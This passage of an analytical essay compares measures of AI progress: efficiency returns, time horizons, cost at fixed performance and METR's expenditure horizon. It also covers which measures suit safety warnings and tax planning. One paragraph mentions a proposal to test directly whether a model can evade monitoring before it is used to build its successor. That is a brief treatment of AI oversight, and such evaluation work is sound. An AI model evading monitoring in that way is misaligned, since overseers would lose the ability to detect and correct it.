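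The estimate for efficiency is barely high enough and very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, efficiency was high enough in 56% of cases and capability in 85%, but both were high enough in only 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of cases, which is a firmer result.

Several of the statistics that companies and evaluators publish therefore measure the less important constraint. In the model, knowing exactly how fast time horizons grow would remove almost none of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing the rate of efficiency progress (how fast the computation needed for the same performance falls) would remove 45% of it. The best available estimate of that rate is about 3.2-fold a year, but it comes from a small set of open models on a single science test, and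 anything from 1.5-fold to almost 7-fold is plausible.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments, which could hold progress back even if both returns are high. It also treats doing a task brilliantly as equivalent to doing it adequately at low cost. An AI with better research judgement than any person would count as more efficient in the model, but the improvement wouldn't show up in data on the cost of reaching a fixed test score. Efficiency in Tadepalli's sense may therefore be growing faster than the main estimate. These problems are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers, but companies should still publish their running costs at a fixed level of performance alongside their records.

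### Choosing a measure for a purpose

The table compares the main candidates. "Leads" and "lags" are relative to AI's large effects on society.

| Measure | Leads or lags? | Can outsiders see it? | Can developers game it? | Does it jump for trivial reasons? | What it tracks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | Lags, perhaps by years | Yes | Hardly | Rarely, though price weights matter | Total economic effect |
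| Time from 20% to all tasks | Starts early, but its length is known only at the end | Only through rough estimates | By choosing favourable definitions | Yes, if people reclassify tasks | Time to adapt |
| Capability index | Leads | For released models | Yes, by training for the tests | Yes, if the tests change | Skill at well-specified tasks |
| Pretraining loss | Leads | Only if companies publish it | Yes, by relying on later training | Yes, if the text or tokens change | Strength before reinforcement learning |
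| Revenue | Leads output, lags capability | Mostly | With difficulty | Yes, after releases and price changes | What customers will pay for |
| Share of research automated | Leads | No | Yes, by redefining tasks | Yes, if the weights change | How widely AI can help with research |
| Speed-up of AI research | Leads | Only through evaluators | By choosing a slow baseline | Yes, if the baseline changes | How soon stronger models will arrive |
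| Cost of a fixed level of performance | Leads | Partly, through prices | Yes, by selling at a loss | Yes, after a price cut | How many AI workers a company can run |

For safety warnings, timing matters more than precision, because a false alarm causes some delay but a late warning may be useless. The best measures to start with are therefore the speed-up of research and the scores of unreleased models, checked by evaluators inside the companies. Neither measure shows whether people can still control the models. Kaplan's proposal adds direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and would have companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. This combination seems better than any single limit, because a company that games one measure may still be detected by another.

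Governments planning for taxes or unemployment need to know how employers are using AI, so revenue and surveys of use at work are more relevant to them than loss. They also need figures for particular occupations, because world output could grow normally while AI took over most of the work in one profession. Planners can get some notice from capability indices, as long as they allow for the years companies may take to reorganise.

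World output is a weak test of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep most useful AI off the market, so flat output could mean either that AI is weak or that nobody is allowed to sell it. A fairer test would compare the cost of doing the same valuable work with successive models, including unreleased ones. Christiano would expect a series of useful but expensive systems, with the cost falling from one to the next. On Yudkowsky's view, a model that can't do the work at any price could come shortly before one that easily does it better than people.

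METR has tried something similar for AI research with its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and people achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than people below that budget and less above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving an entry that people had already refined heavily.

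GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. That looks more like Christiano's weak early systems than a sudden leap, but it is only one contest, and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain. The horizon could also jump even if ability did not. If an AI's returns are close to people's over a wide range of budgets, a small price cut could greatly change the budget at which they are equal.
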